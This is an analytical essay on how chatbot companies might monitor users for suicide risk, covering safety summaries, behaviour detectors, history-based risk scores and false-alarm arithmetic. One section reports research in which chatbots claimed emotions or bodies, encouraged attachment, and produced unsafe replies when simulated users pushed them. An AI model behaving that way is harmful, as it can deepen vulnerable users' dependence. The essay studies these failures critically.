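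It would probably be better to record flags and total use separately than to track only the share of messages flagged, because spending hours more each day with a chatbot may be a warning sign in itself. The Raines also allege that their son went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If so, the share of his messages flagged may have risen far less than the weekly count, perhaps hardly at all, and a monitor that tracked only the share could have missed the change.

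Maya's count stays at zero because the counter only adds up the classifier's flags, and none of her three requests would trigger one.

### Carrying a written note

Unlike a count, a note can record the reason for a concern. One line saying that the user is drafting a novel about a woman preparing to die would explain Daniel's 20 flags a week.

OpenAI's safety summaries, announced in May 2026, are notes of this kind. A model trained for safety reasoning writes down facts that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. If a summary later becomes relevant to a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can use it to calm the situation, refuse to give details or suggest something safer. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use such context more carefully. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context might be relevant and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

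In its announcement, OpenAI did not say how many days a summary lasts, what triggers one, how many users have one or whether staff can read them. It also did not say whether a summary can contribute to an alert to a user's Trusted Contact. If it can, a mistaken note would be a much bigger problem.

For Maya, the most important missing detail is when the model writes the summary. If it writes one at the end of each conversation, a question about finding a home for an old dog would not seem worth noting, so there would be nothing to connect the later thank-you letter to. The model could instead search older chats once something seems wrong, which might connect all three requests. But something would still have to prompt the search, and the company would have to keep everyone's old chats available for it. Writing notes about harmless-looking conversations would also work, but the company would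 then have notes on nearly everybody.

OpenAI's own example falls in between, because the first conversation already contains subtle signs of harmful intent. Safety summaries work best in this situation.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI tested ChatGPT on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations and measured how often it gave the intended safe response. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the safe-response performance of GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. In long single conversations, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively.

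OpenAI did not publish a starting rate for any of these figures. If 39% is a relative improvement, a model that began by responding safely 50% of the time would have ended at about 70%, and one that began at 20% would have ended at about 28%. If it means 39 percentage points, the model that began at 50% would have ended at 89%. Because performance can't exceed 100%, the starting rate was at most 72% if the improvement is relative and 61% if it is in percentage points. Either way, the model was failing at least 28% of these deliberately hard tests before the change.

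OpenAI also had the summaries graded, in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factuality. An average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries contain a small error. But if the scale runs from 1 to 5, it could also mean that about 83% are perfect and 17% get the lowest possible score. These two cases would have very different consequences for users, and OpenAI didn't publish the spread of the scores or explain who or what did the grading.

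The tests provide little evidence about false alarms. OpenAI checked whether the extra context made ordinary chats worse and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences. That doesn't show how often the system writes a note about a person who was never at risk, or how ChatGPT then treats that person when a sensitive subject comes up. If Daniel's note didn't mention his novel, ChatGPT might chat normally about his holiday plans but no longer help with his last chapter.

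A fair test would include conversations from people like Daniel alongside the high-risk ones and report how often each group got a note and a more cautious reply. It would also help to compare the summaries with simpler alternatives, such as showing the model the relevant old messages. Without that comparison, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the notes and how much from training ChatGPT to be more careful with context. The conversations were constructed for the test, so the results can't show whether anyone was safer afterwards.

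In cybersecurity, OpenAI makes a similar case for looking across conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic plans to require 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, also for security. This plan doesn't show that Claude carries signs of self-harm risk from one conversation to another, since data can be kept without being used in later replies. The multi-turn self-harm tests that Anthropic published in December 2025 covered whole exchanges, apparently of about 15 turns, and Anthropic reported only overall results.

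### Notes that are old or wrong

A note that was accurate when the model wrote it can be misleading a month later. Suppose a man tells a chatbot in March that he has been thinking about suicide. He starts treatment and feels better by May, then asks about the side effects of his new medicine. A cautious chatbot that has the March note might treat this ordinary medical question as a crisis, but one without the note might miss a relapse.

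*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the health technology company Sword Health that takes the earlier conversation into account. Like the classifier in the support app Ash, it checks messages in two stages. The second stage looks for signs of current risk and, sensibly, treats a past disclosure as neither safe nor dangerous by itself. The system then instructs the chatbot to respond suitably if the risk is confirmed, or to ask the user if the signs are ambiguous.

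The team tested the system in 662 simulated conversations, with a language model playing the patient and licensed psychologists labelling every turn. For self-harm, sensitivity was 91% and specificity 100%. The system's first flag typically came at the same turn where the psychologists identified the risk, although on average it was about two turns late. With the full system in place, the estimated share of proper responses from GPT-5-chat rose from 63% to 89%.

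These results are good, but they don't show that the rule works for notes. Every conversation started with no information from earlier ones, and Areias and colleagues did not model risk over repeated conversations. Three-quarters of the conversations also involved risk to the patient or somebody else, a far higher proportion than would occur with a general chatbot. The team recommends treating signals from individual turns as inputs to an ongoing assessment, not as final conclusions.

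Following the rule would at least change what a note contains. "User is suicidal" is an undated conclusion. A note that followed the rule would read, "On 3 March, the user said that he had been thinking about suicide and had booked a doctor's appointment." The chatbot could then take account of how old the information is and ask how things have gone since. A reviewer could also spot mistakes more easily by comparing the note with what the user wrote.

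An expiry date gives some protection against old notes, provided that an old note can't lead to a new one. If a note lasts 30 days and makes the system more likely to flag later conversations, Daniel's note could lead it to flag another page of his novel. That flag would produce a new note, and the 30 days would start again. One misreading could keep him under suspicion for a year. To avoid this, the system could first judge each new conversation without the old note, and create another note only if that conversation justifies one by itself. The drawback is that the system would then no longer combine faint signs spread over many weeks, which was the reason for keeping notes.

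Notes can also make a user seem safer than they are. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyers argue that Adam Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around ChatGPT's warnings. If a user falsely claims to be writing fiction, a summary that records the claim as fact could make every later message look harmless. Daniel could also become suicidal while writing his book. A careful note would therefore record that the user said he was writing a novel, which leaves room for doubt, and the chatbot would still respond to clear signs of present danger.

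Relying on notes and warning counts assumes that what people write is a reasonable guide to their state of mind. *It is the journey not the destination* warns that two people can write much the same thing in very different states of mind. It proposes collecting information directly from people, such as how they slept and what they did after a conversation. A chatbot can do a little of this by asking, and a note may be most useful as a reason to ask.

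### Tracking the chatbot instead of the user

The third design assesses the chatbot's replies rather than the user. A company controls what its chatbot writes, so it can look for replies that might do harm and see whether they are becoming more common. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by their son, a ratio of about six to one. But counting mentions has the same weakness here as it does for users, since a reply that offers a crisis line may also mention suicide.

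Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built more specific detectors for eight chatbot behaviours that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm. In four of these, the chatbot presents itself as human-like by claiming consciousness, a life history, a body or emotions. The other four are encouraging attachment by appealing to its own needs, presenting itself as a replacement for human relationships, promising to agree whatever happens, and helping someone invade another person's privacy.

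The best version also works in two stages. A simple model flags possible cases, and a large language model then judges only those. The team set the first model's threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of cases in tuning. On 10,066 replies from WildChat, a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, this setup reduced calls to the larger model by about 97%, which makes it practical to run continuously.

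Averaged over the eight behaviours, precision was 0.86 and recall 0.76, so about 14% of detections were wrong and the system missed about a quarter of real cases. It was weakest on claims of emotion, where every version the team tried had an F1 below 0.6. The reference labels came from a single human annotator. The test replies were synthetic and deliberately rich in the eight behaviours, so precision on ordinary conversations could be quite different.

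Akpinar and colleagues then ran the detectors on 705 conversations from a study of people whose chats involved delusions. Detections came in clusters. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was about seven times as likely as an average reply to encourage it too. For claims of emotion, it was nearly four times as likely. This supports looking at patterns instead of single replies, but the team found the clusters within conversations and didn't test whether they continue from one conversation to the next.

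Someone who enjoys role-play could also collect a long record of detections, whether or not the detections were correct. In conversations that users of the companion app Replika had posted online, the language model used alone flagged more than a quarter of the chatbot's replies for claiming to have a physical body. Most of the flagged replies contained role-play stage directions, in which the chatbot narrates an action such as sitting down beside the user. Akpinar and colleagues could not tell whether the model was detecting real claims or misreading the fiction.

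Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to produce an unsafe reply. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companions to simulated users who were instructed to push them towards harmful behaviour. On average, 9.8% of conversations with one reply were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of those with seven replies. This increase doesn't mean that later replies were more likely to be unsafe, because if every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, about half of the seven-reply conversations would have contained an unsafe one. It is still a good reason to check more than the opening reply, as 84% of the unsafe seven-reply conversations were safe at first. Self-harm was only one of the 13 categories tested.

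A record of the chatbot's behaviour contains almost no information about the user's state, which is its main limitation for monitoring suicide risk. Careful replies to a suicidal person will produce no detections, and an affectionate companion may produce hundreds with a contented user. Akpinar and colleagues warn that a detection is not evidence of harm to any user and should not be used to judge individual users or conversations. The eight behaviours they detect do not include failing to respond to suicidal thoughts, and they did not link detections to what later happened to users.

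The design is therefore better suited to finding faults in a model than to finding people in danger. If a new version of a chatbot starts encouraging attachment twice as often as the old one, its developer can fix that without identifying any users. A false alarm wastes some engineering time but sends no message to anyone's relatives. These advantages depend on the company counting detections by model. If it counts the chatbot's affectionate replies by user instead, it creates a record of how each person uses the chatbot in private.

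## Scoring a person's risk from their whole history

A full user-level risk score uses a person's whole history, including the conversations that looked harmless, which a running count of flags leaves out. In principle, the score could rise even for Maya.

### How to build a score

The builders first need a label, which is the answer the program will learn to predict. It should come from outside the chats, such as from a questionnaire, a hospital record or a death register. If people label users by reading their chats, the program can only learn to reproduce those readers' judgments.

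Next, the builders turn each history into features, which are numbers that a program can compare across people. Language features include how often someone writes "I" or uses absolute words such as "always" and "never". Other features might be the share of conversations about mental health and the share that take place late at night. Features can also compare a person's recent weeks with their own earlier months, so that a long-standing habit of chatting at 3 a.m. doesn't count as a change for the worse.

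A model then learns how much weight to give each feature. One of the simplest models, logistic regression, adds up the weighted features to get the logarithm of the odds that the label applies:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the estimated probability, each x is a feature and each b is a weight. If late-night use had a weight of 0.3 per standard deviation, a user whose late-night use was one standard deviation above average would have about 1.35 times the odds of an otherwise identical user with average late-night use.

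The last step is to test the model on people whose conversations were not used to train it. If half of Maya's conversations were in the training data and half in the test data, the model might recognise her, and its accuracy would look better than it is. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the people into five groups, train the model on four and score the fifth. They repeat this until everyone has a score from a model trained without their conversations.

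Chat histories are hard to score. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) points out that real conversations often run to tens or hundreds of rounds and include uploaded documents and made-up stories. Unless the builders remove this text, a program will count the narrator's words in Daniel's story as Daniel's own.

### The argument for using everything

The case for scoring whole histories makes four claims:

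1. A person's risk leaves traces in what they write to a chatbot, even if they never mention suicide.
2. These traces add up, so a long history is more informative than a single conversation.
3. They differ enough between people at risk and everyone else to tell the two apart.
4. The score rises early enough for somebody to help.

All four have to hold. A score that separates people perfectly is no use if it rises a week after the attempt.

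### Traces in 766 histories

The best evidence from chatbot users is about depression. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analysed 187,093 conversations donated by 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. A typical participant contributed about 105 conversations from 13 different months. Each participant also completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about eight symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. Scores were 10 or more, the usual threshold for moderate symptoms, for 195 of the 766 participants.

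Mental health was the topic of 5.7% of ChatGPT conversations in the higher-scoring group and 3.1% in the other. The higher-scoring group also had more of its conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%), sought emotional support more often (11.3% against 5.3%), and used "I" and similar words more. These differences remained when the team adjusted for factors such as age, gender and amount of use. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the topic and support labels, and nobody validated them clinically, but the timing and word counts don't depend on the model.

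So depression leaves traces on average, including in conversations that would look ordinary one at a time. But 32 of the 195 people with higher scores had no conversations to analyze from the two weeks before the survey, although everyone in the study had said they used ChatGPT at least weekly.

Data on suicide attempts has the same problem. *Community-level Research on Suicidality Prediction in a Secure Environment* (MacAvaney, Mittu and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 research competition that used Twitter histories donated by people who had survived an attempt or by relatives of people who had died. Of the 250 users with a dated attempt and some earlier posts, only 68 had posted in the 30 days before the attempt, and 97 in the six months before. People may write to a chatbot more often than they tweet, but a risk score would still have no recent messages to use for anyone who hadn't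 written lately.

Sehgal and colleagues' results are also about depression, not suicide. The PHQ-8 leaves out the PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death and self-harm. Many people with depression never become suicidal, and some people who attempt suicide would not reach the threshold for moderate depression.

### How much history is enough

Sehgal and colleagues repeated their comparisons using only recent conversations. The table shows the group differences as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

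| History used | Median conversations per person | Share about mental health (d) | Share with negative self-focus (d) | "I" and similar words (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past 14 days | 7 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Past 30 days | 12 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Past 60 days | 21 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Past 90 days | 31 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Everything | 105.5 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

Using three months of conversations instead of two weeks made the groups easier to tell apart, probably because a few conversations are a noisy sample of a person's life. Adding conversations from more than three months back barely helped, which makes sense because the questionnaire asks about the past two weeks and older conversations may describe a state that has passed.

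If the same were true of suicide risk, a company would have little reason to score years of chats. But these differences between groups don't measure predictive accuracy, and chance could explain some of the variation between rows. Predicting suicide risk might also require older chats, because a user might have mentioned a past attempt only once, two years ago.

*CLPsych 2019 Shared Task* (Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues, 2019) tested more directly whether extra history makes risk ratings more accurate. The competition gave teams the Reddit posts of 621 people who had written on r/SuicideWatch, with each person's risk rated from none to severe. The best official entry had a macro F1 of 0.481 using the SuicideWatch posts alone. When teams could also use everything else these people had posted on Reddit, the best score was 0.457. A program that rated everyone "severe" would have scored about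 0.15.

The wider history therefore didn't help, but the test was unlikely to show a benefit because the raters had seen only the SuicideWatch posts. A program that found real danger in someone's posts about cooking or work would have lost marks for it. In a third version, teams had to pick out the people at risk from among hundreds of ordinary users, using only everyday posts. The best official score was 0.268, which is poor for the kind of screening that would catch Maya, although the programs were far weaker than today's.

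### Telling one person from another

Sehgal and colleagues also tried to predict which of their 766 participants had scored 10 or more. They used logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation on three kinds of language features, taken from the user's text, ChatGPT's replies or both. The best model used counts of the user's words in categories such as pronouns, anxiety and work, and its AUROC was only 0.591. With this many participants, the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.54 and 0.64.

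At the standard threshold, the model had a recall of 0.487 and a precision of 0.341. That means it caught about 95 of the 195 people with higher scores and flagged about 279 people in total, of whom about 184 were false alarms.

| | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | PHQ-8 below 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 184 | 279 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 387 | 487 |
| Total | 195 | 571 | 766 |

The false-alarm rate was 184 out of 571, or 32%, which gives a positive likelihood ratio of 0.487 / 0.322, or about 1.5. Before any flag, a participant had a 25% chance of being in the higher-scoring group. A flag raised that chance to 34%, and no flag lowered it to 21%.

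Knowing only a participant's gender would have been almost as informative. Women made up 58% of the higher-scoring group and 43% of the other. A rule that ignored the chats and flagged every woman would have had a recall of 58%, a precision of 31% and an AUROC of about 0.575. The model's scores may partly have reflected gender, because the word most strongly linked to higher scores in users' own text was "her". That word would appear in Maya's letter about her sister and on nearly every page of Daniel's novel about a woman preparing to die.

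The clear group differences lead to poor predictions because the two groups still overlap heavily. With 766 people, even a modest difference between averages is unlikely to be chance. If a feature follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, its AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The largest difference in the study was in seeking support, with a d of 0.46, which would give an AUROC of only about 0.63. This is a rough guide because the real distributions are lopsided.

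Sehgal and colleagues conclude that their model is too weak for screening or triage, or to justify silently screening private histories. This is right for the model they tested, but it leaves open what a stronger one could do. Word counts ignore order and context, so they can't distinguish "I can't go on" from "I can't go on Tuesday". The model also had no access to the timing of conversations or to GPT-4o-mini's labels, even though both differed between the groups. A current language model that could work through a whole history might do much better, but this evidence doesn't show how much.

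The Twitter competition used a more relevant label, an actual suicide attempt. MacAvaney and colleagues paired each person who had attempted suicide with someone of the same gender and similar age who had posted about as often. In the 30-day version, the final test included 22 people, 11 of whom had attempted suicide. One team's main entry had an AUROC of 0.678. It flagged 5 of the 11 people who had attempted suicide and 3 of the 11 who had not.

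*Learning Models for Suicide Prediction from Social Media Posts* (Wang, 2021) reports a better-looking result for the same 30-day task, with an F1 of 0.741 and an F2, which gives sensitivity more weight, of 0.833. On this test set, the program could get both scores only by catching 10 of the 11 cases and wrongly flagging 6 of the other 11 people. Its positive likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.7, the same as for the entry that caught only five. A flag from either program would raise the odds that someone is a true case by the same factor, but the second program raised more flags.

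With so few people, both figures are very uncertain. For the entry with an AUROC of 0.678, the plausible range runs from about 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, to about 0.9.

### Arriving in time

Accuracy measures such as AUROC give a program full credit even when its warning comes too late. The yearly eRisk competition aims to correct this. In its 2025 depression task, programs received each Reddit user's discussions one at a time (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*). After each discussion, a program could either wait for more or raise an alarm, which was final.

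One of eRisk's measures, ERDE, is an error score that penalises correct alarms more the later they come. The organisers themselves find it hard to interpret, partly because the penalty rises so steeply. They now also report a latency-weighted F1, which multiplies the ordinary F1 by a speed factor. The penalty for a correct alarm after k posts is:

penalty(k) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−0.0078(k − 1)))

The speed factor is 1 minus the median penalty. An alarm after the first post has no penalty, one after eight posts lowers the score by about 3%, and one after about 142 posts halves it.

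The best entry had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.94 among 102 users with depression and 807 without. It needed a median of only eight posts, so its F1 fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 after the adjustment for speed. Several other entries flagged every user after one or two posts, which caught everyone with depression but made 89% of their alarms false.

The best entry's likelihood ratio works out at about 26, compared with 1.5 for ChatGPT histories. Much of the gap probably comes from how eRisk identifies depressed users. It has generally searched for explicit statements, such as a user mentioning a diagnosis, and people who announce a diagnosis on Reddit may well discuss depression openly elsewhere. After just one post per user, the ten people the best entry ranked highest were all in the depressed group, which suggests that some of those posts made the answer fairly obvious.

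"Early" in eRisk also means early in the user's record, which for the depressed users spanned more than four and a half years on average. An alarm after eight posts might come long before or long after someone became depressed. Counting posts is a poor way to measure time for suicide risk, because eight chatbot messages might take ten minutes or two months. The number of days between the alarm and the event would be a better measure.

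The Twitter competition had dates but left out the hardest part of the timing problem, because the organisers ended each window at the attempt, or at the matching date for someone who had made none. A live system has no known end date, so it has to score the same person every day for years, with a new chance of a false alarm each time.

Repeated phone surveys, known as ecological momentary assessment, come closer to tracking risk as it changes. Researchers send people a few short questions several times a day about their mood and any suicidal thoughts. They can then test whether a person's answers or chats in the morning predict their answers that night. Zuromski and colleagues note that researchers have used this method successfully with high-risk adolescents.

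The label in these studies is the person's own report from a few hours later, which is better than a stranger's reading of old posts. However, the studies predict reports of suicidal thoughts, which is different from predicting an attempt. People may also stop answering when they feel worst, so the missing surveys could be the important ones. If a person will answer a direct question every day, a company may learn little more by analysing their chats.

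### Ratings are not outcomes

Much of the research on scoring people's risk from their posts has no record of what happened to those people. Its labels are other people's ratings of the same posts.

Zirikly and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and treat the ratings as a starting point. They had ratings from both clinicians and crowdworkers. They used the crowdworkers' ratings for the competition, although the crowdworkers agreed with one another much less than the clinicians did (agreement scores of 0.55 and 0.81). Krishnan and colleagues list another Reddit collection, in which four psychiatrists graded 500 users.

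Newer competitions have kept the same kind of label. *The 3rd IEEE BigData Challenge Cup* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one based on 237 users of r/SuicideWatch, whom trained researchers sorted into four risk levels. Teams must predict each user's level and identify the evidence for it, including protective factors such as family support or ways of coping. This is an improvement because a reviewer can check the evidence, and because a score that counts only bad signs will overrate the risk for people who have plenty of help. However, the labels still record the researchers' judgments rather than what later happened to the users.

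*Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* (2025), the source of those 237 users, uses a person's earlier posts to predict their later risk level. That level is also a rating of what the person wrote, so the program predicts how a reader would rate the person's next posts.

The 2026 CLPsych competition covered changes in a person's mental state over a series of posts. In *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026) had three language models vote on the dominant state in each post, then used the results to find moments of change. Their entry came first in one part of judging the state and fourth in finding the changes. Comparing people with their own past is a sensible way to monitor them, but a change in someone's posts doesn't show that they are about to harm themselves.

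| Source | Text | What the label records | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | ChatGPT histories | Depressive symptoms in the past two weeks | The users, in a questionnaire |
| Parapar and colleagues | Reddit discussions | Depression | Mainly the users, in their own posts |
| Zirikly and colleagues | Reddit posts | Apparent suicide risk | Crowdworkers who read the SuicideWatch posts |
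| Li and colleagues | SuicideWatch posts | Apparent suicide risk | Trained researchers who read the posts |
| MacAvaney and colleagues | Tweets | A dated suicide attempt | Users or bereaved relatives, in a questionnaire |

Suppose a man posts only cheerful messages and attempts suicide the next week. An expert who reads his posts will rate him as low risk, so a program scored against that rating is marked correct if it agrees and wrong if it recognises the danger. High agreement between experts doesn't solve this, because the same posts can mislead all of them. Concealment is common. Zirikly and colleagues cite a review of 70 studies which found that, among people who died by suicide and were not in psychiatric treatment, 80% had denied suicidal thoughts when a general practitioner asked.

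Ratings are still a reasonable test of detection, but they can't show that a score predicts what the person will do.

### The missing study

Zuromski and colleagues found almost no research on live detection in consumer chatbots. Another review from August 2026, *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found no published trial that had deployed a language-model system with adolescents and linked its alerts to what happened to those adolescents. A study to fill this gap would need chat histories and outcomes for the same people.

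Participants would first have to agree to share their conversations. Zuromski and colleagues suggest two ways to collect them. Researchers could run their own copy of a chatbot and record every message with its time, but people may behave differently on an unfamiliar service. Participants could instead download and send in their ordinary chats, which is more realistic but more work for them. People might leave out their most sensitive conversations, so the researchers would need to record how often that happened.

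To measure outcomes, the study could track suicidal thoughts from day to day with short phone surveys, and also use regular Columbia interviews, hospital records and a death register. It would have to follow everyone, including people no program had flagged, to find out whom the programs had missed.

The main comparison would be between three programs tested on the same people. Each week, a message-level classifier would score each person by their most worrying message, a conversation-level monitor would score them by their most worrying conversation, and a history model would score them using everything up to that day. The researchers would fix all three programs in advance and test them on people whose data had not been used to build them. They would set the thresholds so that each program flagged the same number of people, perhaps 1% a week, and count how many later attempts each program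 caught and how many days ahead.

The same comparison should include two simpler methods. One would use only a few basic facts, such as age, gender and any past attempt, because the ChatGPT study shows that a language score may add little to them. The other would ask people directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. If the history model caught no more attempts than these methods, a company would have little reason to keep the histories. The company could also test whether notes such as OpenAI's safety summaries work as well as the full record.

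The results should include more than AUROC. Li, Huang and colleagues call for studies to report calibration, meaning whether about 10% of the people given a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. They also want studies to report results for different groups, the number of alerts staff handle, the time until a person reviews each alert, and any unintended harm. Group results would be especially important for a score that might be partly detecting gender.

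Researchers would have to act if they learned that a participant was in immediate danger, and preventing self-harm could make a correct warning look wrong. Hospital admissions may have had this effect in the Stockholm study. The new study's team couldn't avoid the problem entirely, but it could set rules beforehand for when to intervene, base them on the surveys and interviews instead of the programs' scores, and record every intervention.

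Protecting privacy would be difficult but manageable. In the Twitter competition, all the teams worked inside a secure system with no internet access, and staff checked everything that went in or out. The work was slow, and only 5 of the 21 teams that signed up submitted entries by the deadline. Still, outside researchers could test their programs on real attempts without removing anyone's posts from the system.

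The biggest obstacle would be recruiting enough participants. If 1 in 200 attempted suicide during the study, researchers would need 40,000 people to observe 200 attempts. Recruiting people in or just out of psychiatric hospital would reduce that number considerably, and Zuromski and colleagues suggest an inpatient unit as a possible starting point. But researchers would then have to measure the false alarm rate in a separate sample of ordinary users, who make up nearly everyone a chatbot company would score.

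## Why a rare outcome produces mostly false alarms

Ordinary users vastly outnumber users at risk of self-harm, so even an accurate monitor can flag more ordinary users than users at risk. The share of flags that are false depends on the base rate, the sensitivity and the specificity.

### One million users in one week

If a million people use a chatbot in the same week and OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% applies, 1,500 of them have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 998,500 don't. Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

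| | Signs present | Signs absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor catches 1,350 of the 1,500 people, but it also flags 1% of everyone else. The positive predictive value (PPV) is 1,350 / 11,335, or 12%. With p for the base rate, the general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

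Increasing the specificity to 99.9% cuts the false flags to about 1,000 and raises the PPV from 12% to 57%. Increasing the sensitivity to 100% instead would raise the PPV only to 13%. Most flags are right only if the monitor wrongly flags fewer than about one in 740 people without signs.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The ratio of true flags to false flags is (sensitivity × cases) / ((1 − specificity) × non-cases), which rearranges to:

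posterior odds = prior odds × LR+

Before any flag, the odds are 1,500 to 998,500, or about 1 to 666. At 99% specificity, the positive likelihood ratio (LR+) is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, so the odds after a flag are 90 to 666. At 99.9% specificity, the LR+ is 900 and the odds are 900 to 666.

This form separates the monitor's accuracy (the LR+) from how common cases are in the population (the prior odds). The monitor has a PPV of 12% in use, but its PPV would be 99% on a test set where half the users are cases, because the prior odds would be 1 to 1. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* that some published PPVs are high for this reason.

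The formula also helps to transfer results from one service to another. In the random sample of conversations from the support app Ash, 1% contained real signs, and the language-model judge had a PPV of 55%. With the same sensitivity and specificity at a base rate of 0.15%, its PPV would be about 15%. The judge might do better on a general chatbot, where far more of the harmless conversations are about recipes and homework. But Stamatis and colleagues give a confidence interval of 98.1% to 99.7% for its specificity, and that uncertainty alone means the PPV at the lower base rate could be anywhere from 7% to 33%.

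OpenAI accepts "some false positives" to get useful recall, and in the same footnote compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the 0.15% estimate is right, explicit signs of suicidal planning are 15 times as common as that disease. If false alarms inflated the estimate and the true rate is 0.05%, the PPV of the assumed monitor falls to 4% at 99% specificity and 31% at 99.9%.

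### The same flags, judged against death

The target could also be whether users die by suicide within a year, rather than what they say. Spittal and colleagues use a base rate of 0.01% for the general population, which would mean 100 deaths among the million users. Nobody has published the rate for chatbot users. With an LR+ of 10, slightly above the averages the team found for clinical prediction models, the odds rise from 1 to 9,999 to 10 to 9,999, giving a PPV of about 0.1%.

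Suppose the monitor with 99.9% specificity flags 2,349 people, and a flag multiplies the odds of death within a year by 10. About 1,350 of them have expressed suicidal planning or intent, so more than half of the flags are correct. Only about two of those flagged will die by suicide within the year, and the monitor will have missed about 98 of the 100 deaths. The risk among flagged users could well be higher, but even if it matched the 1% found among the higher-scoring patients at Stockholm's psychiatric emergency department, only about 23 of the 2,349 would die.

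A company could therefore reasonably use this monitor to decide which replies should mention a helpline, but it would be nearly useless for predicting who will die.

An LR+ of 10 is worth much more in a population where the outcome is common, as Spittal and colleagues' calculations show:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV at an LR+ of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
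| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Shortening the time window makes prediction harder, because fewer people die by suicide in a week than in a year. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, modelled this for patients who had just left psychiatric hospital, using a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%. For each correct prediction, they calculated about 77 false positives over a year, 660 over a week and 4,600 over a single day. The one-day window is the relevant one for a reviewer deciding whether to alert somebody's family tonight.

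The model probably exaggerates the effect for a live monitor because it applies the same sensitivity and specificity to every window, and those figures come from studies that followed patients for about five years on average. A message about what someone intends to do tonight is much stronger evidence about tonight than about the next five years, so its LR+ should be higher for the shorter window. The size of the increase is unknown, but the LR+ would have to be about 60 times as high to cancel out the difference between a day and a year.

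### A year of weekly checks

A monitor checks each user repeatedly. If its weekly specificity is 99.9% and its errors are independent from week to week, a user who is never at risk has a 95% chance (0.999⁵²) of going a year without a flag. The monitor therefore flags about 5% of such users at least once a year. At 99% specificity, it flags 41% of them.

Errors are unlikely to be independent. In the extreme case, the monitor flags the same 0.1% of users every week because something about how they use the chatbot sets it off. Among a million users who are never at risk, this produces 52,000 false flags a year, which fall on 1,000 people who get 52 each. Independent errors at the same weekly rate would produce the same total, but spread across about 51,000 people, nearly all of whom would be flagged once.

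The truth is probably in between. Suppose 1% of users are people like Daniel, each with a 5% chance of a false flag in any week, and everyone else has a chance of about 0.05%. The overall specificity is still 99.9%, but the monitor wrongly flags 3.5% of the million users at least once in a year, and half of all false flags fall on the 10,000 people like Daniel. A company that reports only its weekly specificity hides these differences, so it should also report how many people it wrongly flags in a year and how often.

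Repeated checks can also lower the PPV if the company counts people instead of flags. If the same 1,500 users remain at risk all year, the monitor will catch practically all of them. But if its errors are independent, it will also have flagged about 50,600 other people by December, so only 3% of the people flagged were ever at risk. If a different 1,500 people were at risk each week, the figure would be about 60%. A provider that keeps old flags needs to know which case is closer to the truth, because a monitor with a respectable weekly PPV could still produce a list made up almost entirely of people who were never at risk.

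Medical screening has the same problem with far fewer checks. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) studied almost three million breast screening examinations in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*. About 8% of annual digital mammograms led to a false recall for more tests, but over ten years of annual screening an estimated 56% of women would have at least one. For women in their forties, the estimate ranged from 40% to 74% depending on breast density. Dense tissue, like Daniel's novel, persists from one check to the next and makes a false alarm more likely each time.

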